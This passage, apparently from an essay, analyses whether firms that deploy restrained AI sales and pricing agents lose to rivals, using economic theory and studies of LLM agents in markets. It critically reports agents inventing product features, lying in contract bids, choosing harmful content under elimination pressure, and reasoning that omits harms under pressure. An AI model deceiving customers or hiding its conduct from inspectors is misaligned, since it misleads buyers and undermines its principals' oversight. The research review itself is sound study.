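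In the same experiments, the best seller, GPT-4.1, earned 13.3 times the total profit of the worst, GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-R1 came close to GPT-4.1, with 12 times GPT-3.5's profit. A merchant who chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4.1 would therefore have given up more than 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's profit, while one who chose DeepSeek-R1 would have given up about 10 per cent, which is still substantial.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models over the quantity and price of a wholesale order. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. Against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, switching the buyer from GPT-5.2 to the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the gains from trade from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, the same switch lowered the seller's share from 62.1 to 47.7 per cent. As in Zhu and colleagues'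 experiments, a weak agent cost the seller much more than the buyer. This is bad news for the accounting firm, which is choosing a sales agent, although in *Project Deal* a weak agent cost buyers and sellers about the same.

Models of similar general ability can also bargain very differently. When Liang and Xu paired the leading models of three companies, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9 per cent of the gains as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3 per cent. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A firm that treats two agents as nearly equal because their benchmark scores are similar could therefore lose more ground than it expects. To guard against this, the firm can test how well each agent bargains against the kinds of agent its rivals and customers use.

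How a firm sets up its agent can matter more than which model it uses. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share averaged about 67 per cent when the buyer was the more patient side and about 26 per cent when the seller was. Changing which model sold to which moved the buyer's share by only 17 points. A firm chooses how patient its agent is told to be, so it might recover the ground lost through a weaker model, at least until its rival adjusts its own agent.

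This seems to conflict with *Project Deal*, where aggressive instructions made no clear difference. One explanation is that the patience figures were part of the rules and both sides knew them, so they changed the bargaining position and not just the tone. But other evidence suggests ordinary instructions matter too. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found that results varied systematically with who wrote an agent's instructions. In the large competition that *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes, instructions that emphasised dominance helped agents claim more value within a deal, and warmth was linked to overall success.

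Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to agent quality to diminish eventually, so the advantage of a better agent may shrink as all agents improve. They also note that the best human negotiators command high fees in adversarial work partly because they are scarce, whereas a vendor can copy software at almost no cost. A firm that loses too much through restraint can usually buy the same agent as its rival, which limits the lasting damage but also makes restraint easier to abandon.

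### Compounding

Even a small loss can become serious if firms reinvest their profits. If the restrained firm grows one percentage point more slowly than its rival in every period, its size relative to the rival halves in about 69 periods (ln 2 divided by 0.01, if growth compounds continuously). That is about 69 years if a period is a year, but less than six years if it is a month.

Contest sensitivity affects how quickly this happens. In one example, two firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their profits at the end of each year, and the rival earns 20 per cent a year on its capital. With a 5 per cent performance gap and *r* = 1, the restrained firm earns 5 per cent less profit, so it grows at 19 per cent. Its size relative to the rival halves in about 83 years, rather than 69, because growth compounds only once a year. At *r* = 10, its profit is 40 per cent lower, so it grows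 at 12 per cent and its relative size halves in about ten years. These figures assume that profits follow market share and that each firm's return on capital stays constant.

The restrained firm can lose more ground if money buys performance. Perhaps a firm with twice the revenue can improve its agent's performance by 3.5 per cent, by paying for more computing power or better data. Each period's loss of revenue then widens the next period's performance gap. With an initial gap of 5 per cent and *r* = 10, the restrained firm's share falls from 37.5 per cent to 31.7, and eventually settles at about 26. Under these assumptions, the share settles at a positive level if *r* is below 20, and otherwise keeps falling towards zero.

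The gap does not compound if neither reinvestment nor revenue affects later performance. A firm that pays its profits out to its owners, and chooses again whenever better agents appear, stays a roughly constant distance behind its rival. At *r* = 10 and a 5 per cent gap, it would have 37.5 per cent of the market both this year and in ten years. Its owners might find that acceptable, particularly if its true value is higher than its sales reflect.

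### Do markets remove firms that don't maximise?

According to the competitive objection, lost ground will eventually end restraint. This is a version of an old claim in economics. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman compared competition to natural selection. He argued that businesses whose behaviour is roughly consistent with maximising profit prosper and expand, while others lose resources and can survive only with money from outside.

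Armen Alchian made a more modest argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Firms facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will maximise profit, but only those that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck. Other firms then imitate the survivors. On this account, a restrained firm needs only to make a profit, not the highest possible profit. But if rivals with better agents push prices down far enough, a firm that was comfortably profitable may start making losses. Imitation could also end restraint without any firm failing, if managers see a rival doing well and copy its choice of agent.

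Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter challenged the strong version of the claim in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They argued that firms mostly follow established routines, and that competition can select only among the routines firms actually use. Selection also takes time, and conditions may change before the less successful routines disappear. In one of their simulations, firms satisficed by looking for better techniques only when profits fell below a target, and the simulated economy still reproduced the broad pattern of growth in American historical data. This shows that an economy of satisficers can be productive, but it is weaker evidence about a satisficer facing a determined maximiser, because satisficing was the norm in the simulation.

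Mark Schaffer's 1989 article *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* showed that maximising profit may not be the best way to survive. When there are only a few firms, one can get ahead of its rivals by hurting them more than itself. For example, suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output. If each makes 33.3 units, both earn about 1,111, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one raises its output to 40, the price falls, its own profit drops to 1,067, and its rival's drops to 889. The aggressive firm earns less than before but more than its rival, which is an advantage if survival depends on relative profit. Schaffer's result undermines Friedman's claim, but it gives restrained firms little reason for optimism, since the survivor may be more aggressive than a profit maximiser.

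Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a more encouraging result in *Evolution and Market Behavior* in 1992. They found that among investors who save the same fraction of their wealth, selection favours the investment rule with the highest long-run growth rate. That may not be the rule with the highest expected return, because large losses do disproportionate damage when wealth compounds. The same logic applies to a firm's choice of agent. A top-performing agent might make a firm grow by 20 per cent in nine years out of ten, but lead to a lawsuit in the tenth that costs 80 per cent of its capital. Average annual growth would be 10 per cent, yet after ten years the firm would be only 3 per cent larger than when it started. A cautious firm that grew by a steady 5 per cent would be 63 per cent larger. Blume and Easley later qualified their result. If investors can insure against every risk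 and choose their savings optimally, those with accurate beliefs tend to survive and those with mistaken beliefs tend to disappear.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) models firms with uncertain earnings that fail when they run out of cash. A firm that maximises the value of the dividends it pays keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest. A run of bad luck eventually exhausts that reserve, so the firm is certain to fail. A firm that retains more of its earnings is worth less to its owners but has a chance of surviving forever. After long enough, practically all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profit in this sense. For the accounting firm, this supports keeping large reserves more than it supports any particular way of choosing an agent. A restrained firm with little cash could still fail before a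 maximising rival.

### Large productivity gaps persist

Productivity varies widely among companies in the same industry, which would not happen if competition quickly removed the weaker ones. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average about 1.9 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. A plant well below average one year usually keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its disadvantage the next. The 2 to 5 per cent disadvantage that restraint might cause looks small beside these differences.

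Some of the measured difference is error, and some reflects better machines or workers not recorded in the data. Distance or loyal customers may also protect a firm with low productivity. Still, less productive plants close more often than productive ones, so selection does occur, even if slowly.

A performance gap also turns into lost ground faster where customers can switch easily. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which is expensive to transport and therefore sells in local markets. Where demand was dense and customers had many plants nearby, average productivity was higher and differences between plants were smaller, because inefficient plants found it harder to survive. Software can be delivered anywhere at almost no cost, so firms that compete through AI agents may have less protection from rivals than an isolated concrete plant. Their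 protection would have to come from switching costs, differences between products, or trust.

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied what helps plants survive competition. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes a plant's efficiency with the prices it can charge. They instead used data on both quantities and prices for eleven fairly uniform products, such as sugar, concrete and cardboard boxes. Plants that made more from the same inputs were more likely to survive, but so were plants that faced stronger demand, and demand had the larger effect.

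A firm with a slightly worse agent could therefore outlast a more efficient rival if customers prefer to buy from it. Customers might prefer the accounting firm because they trust Agent 12's honest descriptions of the software. Agent 7's promise of the nonexistent tax module also creates demand, for as long as customers believe it.

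## Whether competition rewards the conduct restraint is meant to avoid

A rival's agent may win customers by explaining its software well, or by describing a tax module that doesn't exist. A restrained firm can inspect the top-performing agent and deploy it too if it wins by skill, but has to give up the sales advantage if the agent wins by conduct the firm would reject.

Suppose ten of the twenty sales agents bluff, and the firm's engineers can identify and exclude all ten. If bluffing has no effect on sales, the firm only has half as many agents to choose from, and its best remaining agent scores on average 0.33 standard deviations below the best of all twenty. If bluffing raises an agent's score by one standard deviation, the average gap is about 1.05 standard deviations. More careful inspection can't narrow that gap, because it results from identifying and excluding the agents that bluff.

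### Audiences that cannot check

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's preferences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them as 20 simulated people, each with a different biography. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The models were instructed throughout to stay true to the source material.

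The headline results are a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Both pairs are misleading, because the gains are actually percentage points of win rate and because each pair combines a gain from one training run with a harm from another. In sales, the trained Llama beat the untrained one in 56.3 per cent of comparisons instead of 50, and that run produced only 5.7 per cent more misrepresentation. In the elections pair, the gain came from Llama and the harm from Qwen. The headline result for social media, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, does come from a single run.

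The table gives matched figures for the text-feedback runs. The last two columns show the share of messages that a checking program built on GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
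| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the harms start from a low base. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and the checker's results for the untrained Llama varied by more than that between passes. On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell. "Disinformation" here means any figure not in the source, such as 80 deaths where the article reported 78, so the measure would miss a false claim without a number.

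The misconduct also probably didn't produce the extra sales. Even if every additional misrepresenting pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, that would account for less than 0.2 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in win rate. By the same reasoning, disinformation explains at most 1.6 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media, and populist language at most about half of Qwen's gain in elections. The rest presumably came from ordinary persuasion, or from exaggeration too mild for the checker to flag. Human reviewers agreed with the checker about misrepresentation in 18 of 20 sampled cases, so it probably missed little blatant misrepresentation. A firm that trained its agent this way and threw out every flagged pitch would keep nearly all of the benefit.

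El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Qwen then gained 7.8 points in sales with text feedback, while its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17 to 1.24 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. But misrepresentation and populist language rose in every run with both audiences. Training on an audience's approval therefore seems to push models slightly towards misconduct, though it's much less clear that the misconduct is what makes them more successful.

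*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found far more lying among agents that bid for contracts. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. To bid honestly, each would have to admit that it fails one of the client's conditions. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with the facts. After one session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions.

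After the rewrite, all six models won more often and lied in a larger share of their turns. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent, and the share of turns with a falsehood rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

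There are several problems with treating these figures as strong evidence that lying wins. The agents were already lying in at least 84 per cent of sessions before the rewrite, and the number of false claims per session rose by at most 16 per cent afterwards. This can hardly account for a sevenfold increase in wins, unless the new lies were much better than the old ones. The earlier win rates are also odd. They come from contests in which each bidder made a single offer, and the two bidders' rates add up to at most 16 per cent, although the client's instructions called for it to name a winner every time. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in how often anybody won. Each agent also rewrote its instructions only once, so the experiment can't show where a longer process of adaptation would end.

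Relatively honest agents could also win. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie and to compete by being the best option. With those instructions, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract, though it still said something false in about 40 per cent of its turns. Deception had a clearer advantage when agents applied what they had learned in one scenario to nine new ones. Qwen won all nine after being guided to deceive, but only two-thirds after being guided to be honest. An all-purpose lie may be easier to reuse than an honest pitch, which has to fit the facts of each case.

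The client in these contests could not inspect earlier work, ask for references or refuse to hire the same bidder again. People would probably have done no better in its place, since two human experts who reviewed 50 of the sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96 per cent of the time.

If a principal picks the top performer, telling it to behave seems not to work well. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models told to be honest invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of the listings they wrote in competition with other sellers, and no wording of the instruction reliably fixed this across models.

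### Selection on traits nobody priced

Conduct can also get worse when no agent tries to deceive anyone and no principal wants worse conduct. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers, and received 100 units of currency whether its answer was right or wrong.

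One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no fine, but agents were charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Each agent started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

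The original agents answered 37 per cent of questions correctly and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so they lost an average of roughly 210 units a round under either market's rule. An average agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, agents came to write about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. This second market did not reward wrong answers, but the model gets long multiplications right mainly by writing out the steps, so instructions that saved tokens also produced mistakes. The instructions that survived there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

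The change came entirely from which instructions survived and were copied. The agents could not have planned it, because they did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Rewording might change behaviour even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version that removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but it suggests that rewording tends to make instructions more thorough. The fines may therefore not explain all of the rise to 94 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent is firmer evidence of selection, because rewording alone seemed to raise accuracy.

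The earlier formula, score times correlation, also applies to traits left out of the score, and when the correlation is negative the trait gets worse. Suppose honesty and closing rate have a correlation of −0.3 among the twenty sales agents. The top performer will be 0.56 standard deviations less honest than the average agent, even if the buyer never thought about honesty. An agent drawn at random from the best five will be 0.36 standard deviations less honest. Randomised selection and satisficing therefore slow this drift but do not stop it, since both still favour high scorers. Process-based selection could stop it if the inspectors can recognise honesty.

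One such purchase may do little damage, but the damage adds up when firms keep copying whichever agents have been making money. Alchian described this kind of imitation, and it doesn't require any firm to prefer a dishonest agent.

The experiment was limited to one model, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on writing out the working. The market also paid in full for wrong answers, whereas most customers would soon stop using a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the danger is greater in work that nobody can verify or bothers to verify. Since almost every real buyer pays for tokens, the pressure to cut corners on such work is probably widespread.

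### When misconduct has a price

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which misconduct was a losing strategy. Ten models competed in a simulated online market for memes. In each round, every model chose a meme about a viral event and a community to post it in. Models earned "karma", which represented upvotes, and could see their rivals' totals. Some of the memes were harmful, containing slurs, mockery of disabled people or false claims presented as fact. According to the prompt, edgy or offensive memes had a 30 per cent chance of being removed, which would lose the model karma.

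The three agents that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places. Qwen3-235B came first and GPT-5.1 second, each choosing harmful memes 22 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came third at 23 per cent. Two models from Google's smaller Gemma family chose them about 90 per cent of the time and finished last. The winner earned more than twice as much karma as the last-place agent. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of +0.55 between avoiding harm and earning karma, although the final standings give one of about +0.88.

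Ten agents is a small sample, and the ones at the top were also among the most capable. The Gemma models often misunderstood the events they were posting about, so they might have lost anyway. Comparing each agent with itself avoids the problem of differences in capability. Sakib and colleagues replaced the result of every harmful choice with the same agent's average result from good harmless memes, and found that nine of the ten agents would have earned more.

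But the designers had largely settled this result when they set the payoffs. If *b* is a meme's basic appeal, a successful post in the right community earns 6*b*, and a removed post loses 4*b*. At a 30 per cent removal rate, a harmful meme is worth on average

0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*,

against 6*b* for a harmless meme of equal appeal. The harmful memes had slightly more appeal, but even the best of them was worth only about half as much as the best harmless one, and it was the worse choice in all 98 events. By the designers' calculation, harmful memes become competitive only if the platform removes fewer than about 9 per cent of them. Sakib and colleagues chose the 30 per cent rate to create a dilemma and did not take it from any real platform. The tournament therefore shows that the cleaner agents win if misconduct is expensive enough, which leaves open how expensive it is in real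 markets.

The agents did not act as if they understood these odds. In tests with a single agent, the researchers set a high karma target and told the agent that it would be eliminated if it fell too low. Harmful choices rose in all ten models, by 15 percentage points on average. In follow-up tests with three models, the effect came mainly from the elimination rule. Adding that rule in calm language raised harmful choices by 9 points, while an instruction to pursue karma aggressively made no clear difference. A firm in financial trouble might therefore get worse conduct from its existing agent if it tells the agent what is at stake. Harmful choices rose by a further 9 points on average when the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves.

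Pressure also made the misconduct harder to see. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, its written reasoning mentioned some harm or risk every time without pressure, but only 43 per cent of the time under pressure. The measure is crude because it only looks for words from a fixed list, but the result suggests a problem for process-based selection. An inspector who reads an agent's reasoning in a trial without pressure may get a more candid account than the agent would give when competing under pressure.

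Sakib and colleagues conclude that penalties did not deter the agents. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent after a round without one. This comparison is weak because removals fall mostly on agents that habitually choose harmful memes. In a better test, the researchers raised the stated removal rate from 30 to 50 per cent, and harmful choices did not fall. But when they lowered it to 20 per cent, four models under pressure chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often, so the agents weren't entirely indifferent to the risk.

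A penalty can help a restrained principal even if it deters no agent. The Gemma agents kept posting harmful memes and kept losing karma for it. A principal choosing an agent for the next tournament would therefore have a purely commercial reason to avoid them, and would give up no competitive advantage by showing restraint.

Penalties can change an agent's behaviour too, if something connects the loss to the conduct that caused it. The simulated marketplace that Yang and colleagues built could not check whether listings were true. It saw only complaints, and some of those came from satisfied customers by mistake. After each round it lowered a seller's reputation by

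*c* (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of customers who complained and *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The allowance *τ*, about 7.5 per cent, forgives the complaints that an honest seller would receive anyway. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. With *λ* at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as a seller with none. Yang and colleagues made the penalty steeper at the top on the assumption that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely.

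The agents invented far fewer features when doing so reduced their sales, but only when the software followed each drop in reputation with a note prompting the agent to reconsider what it might have done to cause the drop. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. A principal that deploys an agent in a market with penalties may therefore need to build in this kind of reminder itself.

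A damaged reputation may be too weak a penalty by itself to deter deception. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew the quality of their goods. When buyers could only leave ratings, the sellers misrepresented quality. Sellers deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer, minus a fee for the challenge, if the claim proved false. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human buyers and AI sellers in which deposits also raised the profits of honest sellers, which matters because a restrained firm needs to earn something from its honesty. A firm that expects to close soon also has little reason to protect its reputation. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay, where negative feedback about sellers rose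 by 44 per cent before they left the site.

Agent 7's lie about a tax module would become unprofitable for the accounting firm even if only a small share of customers caught it and cancelled. Helped by its claims about the nonexistent module, Agent 7 made 31 sales per 100 conversations, against Agent 12's 28. If each sale is worth $1,000 and a customer who cancels gets a full refund, Agent 7's advantage disappears once 3 of its 31 customers cancel, or just under one in ten. If each cancellation also costs the firm $1,000 in complaints and lost referrals, half that rate is enough to erase the advantage.

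Competition rewards honesty only if customers can tell who is honest. Some services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, are hard to judge even afterwards, because the customer never learns whether a cheaper option would have worked. Economists call these credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulations of such a market with AI agents as both the experts and their customers. Over repeated dealings, the experts got away with widespread fraud because the customers focused mainly on price. A few experts also attracted the vast majority of the customers. Such a market is especially bad for a restrained principal because customers respond strongly to price and hardly at all to honesty.

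Human customers can also miss a bad deal, as many did in *Project Deal*. But the phantom tax module is easy to detect because customers will look for it in the menu and not find it. A claim that the software finds more tax deductions than its competitors is much harder to check, since a customer would have to prepare the same return twice. The firm could test both claims before choosing an agent. But if its rival's agent makes the second claim falsely, customers may believe it for years, and the firm will keep losing them to the rival.

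## When the restrained choice is the stronger one

A rival often adjusts its behaviour to the agent it expects to face. When it does, the agent that performs best alone may not be the best one to deploy, and a firm can sometimes do better by passing over the top performer. The competitive objection, that a careful firm will lose to a rival with a better agent, is based on the assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed.

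### Agents that change how rivals behave

*Strategic delegation* means choosing an agent partly for how its known character will affect rivals. Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A seller who badly needs a deal can gain by sending a negotiator who doesn't mind walking away, because the buyer then has to offer more. As *An Economy of AI Agents* points out, a principal can do little to change what a human negotiator wants but can choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. But if both sides send agents that are happy to walk away, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

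John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), Steven Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) applied the idea to competing firms. In these models, each owner cares only about profit but can tell a manager to pursue something else.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both use agents that maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

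One owner then changes its agent's goal so that it values each unit it makes at 3 more than the price. This agent makes 6 units. The rival's agent still maximises profit, so it cuts its output to 3, because making more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. The price falls to 3, the first firm earns 18, and its rival earns 9.

In a trial without a rival, the aggressive agent would have lost to a profit-maximising one, because it would make 7.5 units and earn 33.75, while the profit-maximising agent would make 6 and earn 36. The aggressive agent wins against a rival only because the rival responds by making less.

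The rival's owner can do the same thing. When each owner chooses the best agent against the other's, both choose one that adds 2.4 to the value of a unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the price is 2.4, and each earns 11.52. Both would be better off with the agents they started with, but a firm that went back alone would earn only 10.24.

This gives a careful firm a reason to pass over the top scorer, but in favour of an agent more aggressive than the firm wanted. The firm can discourage a rival from sending an aggressive agent by deploying an agent that always makes exactly 4 units. If the rival still sends the agent that values each unit at 3 extra, that agent makes 5.5 units and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by maximising profit. The careful firm's profit also falls, to 10, so this works best as a deterrent. Fershtman and Judd note another drawback of fixing output,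 since an owner who is unsure about demand wants an agent that can respond to it.

### Softer agents in price competition

The result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Suppose each firm's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and production again costs nothing. Two profit-maximising agents each charge 4 and earn 32. If one owner sends an agent committed to a price of 4.29, the rival's agent raises its own price to 4.07. The first firm then earns 32.14 and the rival 33.15. If each owner chooses the best agent against the other's, both firms charge 4.36 and earn 33.3.

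Whether aggression is profitable depends on how the rival responds. A firm that expects its competitor to flood the market produces less, so aggression raises the competitor's profit. But if the firm expects price cuts, it cuts its own prices too, and the competitor does better with a softer agent. For the accounting firm, this is an argument against Agent 4, which undercuts any price it hears. If the rival's agent matches every cut, both firms end up with roughly the customers they had before, at lower prices.

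The gain from being the only soft firm is small, less than half a per cent in this example. It grows as the products become more alike, but with demand of this form it never exceeds 12.5 per cent, and the rival always gains more. If the soft firm's agent is also worse at its job, the gain would probably not cover the resulting loss. The extra profit comes from customers, who pay 4.36 instead of 4.

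### The choice must be visible and hard to reverse

This works only if the rival knows what kind of agent it faces and expects that agent to stay. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives and that owners rarely change them. They think managers would learn these incentives through repeated dealings, and that each owner would want its own manager's incentives to be known.

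The number of competitors matters too, because a firm with many rivals has little influence on any of them. In the quantity example, the best extra value to put on a unit is 2.4 with two firms, 1.07 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred.

AI agents fit these conditions unevenly. Companies generally hide the instructions they give their agents, and a firm can replace an agent overnight. *An Economy of AI Agents* also cites work that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. If they don't, any promise about an agent's character would be less believable.

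Software can make commitments that people can't. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), experiments suggest that delegating to an autonomous agent works as a commitment because it stops people from changing course or reacting emotionally mid-game. Agents might also read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to do this can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where each side would otherwise do better by betraying the other.

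Process-based selection probably suits strategic delegation best, because a firm that chooses an agent for how it works can explain to others how the agent will behave. A rival that knows only that the firm picked at random from the five best agents has much less to respond to.

### Choosing a pricing algorithm

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm can gain by deploying an algorithm that learns slowly. In the model, two firms let algorithms choose between a high price and a low one. The low price earns a firm more whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms end up charging it. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn, but they also earn money while the algorithms are still moving toward the low price.

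In one example, each firm earns 8 when both charge the high price and loses 1 when both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Cutting the price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival (9 instead of 8) but 2 against a low-priced one (−1 instead of −3). As one algorithm moves towards the low price, the other gains more by following, so it speeds up. A firm that learns too fast thus ends the profitable period early.

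Both algorithms start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price. If its rival learns at a speed of 1, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. When both firms choose their speeds strategically, they settle at about 0.48, and high prices take 2.5 units of time to disappear, compared with 1.2 if both learned at a speed of 1. More patient firms choose even slower algorithms.

Faster learning is always better when a firm gains at least as much from undercutting a high-priced rival as from matching a low-priced one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also report, in ongoing work, that firms always want to learn faster when one side's gain is the other's loss, as it would be if they divided a fixed market according to the contest formula. The slow algorithm therefore wins only in some markets, most likely those with loyal customers, limited capacity or tipping points.

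People don't always respond to a rival's algorithm as they do in these models. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) paired 300 participants as competing sellers, who played five games of many rounds each. In every round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and none would pay more than 4. A third of the participants set all their own prices. Another third could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game, and the rest could get its advice but override it.

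The algorithm opened at a price of 4 and stayed there as long as the rival did. If the rival undercut that price, the algorithm charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. The participants knew how it worked and had practised against it.

The table shows average profits per round for participants who could hand over a whole game.

| Who delegated | Delegator's profit | Other seller's profit |
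|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 120 | n/a |
| One seller | 57 | 95 |
| Neither seller | n/a | 50 |

Delegating increased a seller's profit on average, whatever the other seller did. Yet the share of participants who delegated fell by about five percentage points from one game to the next. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one seller delegated, the other repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then charged 1 to restore the high price. While they kept to this pattern, these sellers earned an average of about 105 per round, less than the 120 they could have earned by matching the algorithm's price, but they left the delegator with only 21. Normann and colleagues attribute this to a desire to outperform the other player, which may make sense if survival depends on relative profit, as in Schaffer's example.

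The experiment also shows why commitment matters. Two sellers who both took the algorithm earned 120 each when they couldn't override it but only 69 when they could. The comparison isn't perfect, because different people chose the algorithm in the two conditions. Binding delegation was also easier to recognise. Participants put the chance that their opponent had used the algorithm at 81 per cent when the opponent had and 38 per cent when they hadn't. When the opponent could override the algorithm, the figures were 59 and 46 per cent.

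In the last game, the average price was 3.1 when no algorithm was available, 2.7 when sellers could let one set their prices and 2.2 when they could get advice from one. The algorithm could have kept prices high, but it lowered them because enough people ignored or attacked it.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect when every seller had to commit to a rule. Its 966 participants designed pricing rules that then competed in pairs for 50 rounds without further intervention. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and only the cheaper seller made a sale in each round. Prices averaged 3.4 when participants designed their rules from scratch and 4.1 when they had read a warning about price wars. They averaged 5.3 when participants could also adopt, with one click, a recommended rule that started at 10 and then matched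 the rival's price.

Softer rules kept prices up even against ordinary opponents. Hillenbrand and colleagues matched rules from the first game against rules other participants had designed from scratch. The average price was 3.9 for rules from the group with the one-click option, compared with 3.2 for rules designed from scratch. But this price equals the two sellers' combined profit per round, so it doesn't show whether the softer seller or its rival gained.

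Language models can price softly without being encouraged to. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told models to maximise their own average profit, pairs of models that reasoned at length before answering set an average price of 5.2. A wider mix of pairs, including models that did not reason this way, averaged 3.6, close to the human result. A firm that asks a capable model to design its pricing may therefore get a softer strategy than it expected.

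Because one customer bought one unit in every round, each price increase moved money from customers to sellers. Restraint may survive competition this way by overcharging customers, which could attract antitrust scrutiny. A firm that chose a gentler agent to avoid dishonest sales tactics might find that the agent is also profitable because it doesn't compete hard on price.

### When rivals rely on the same system

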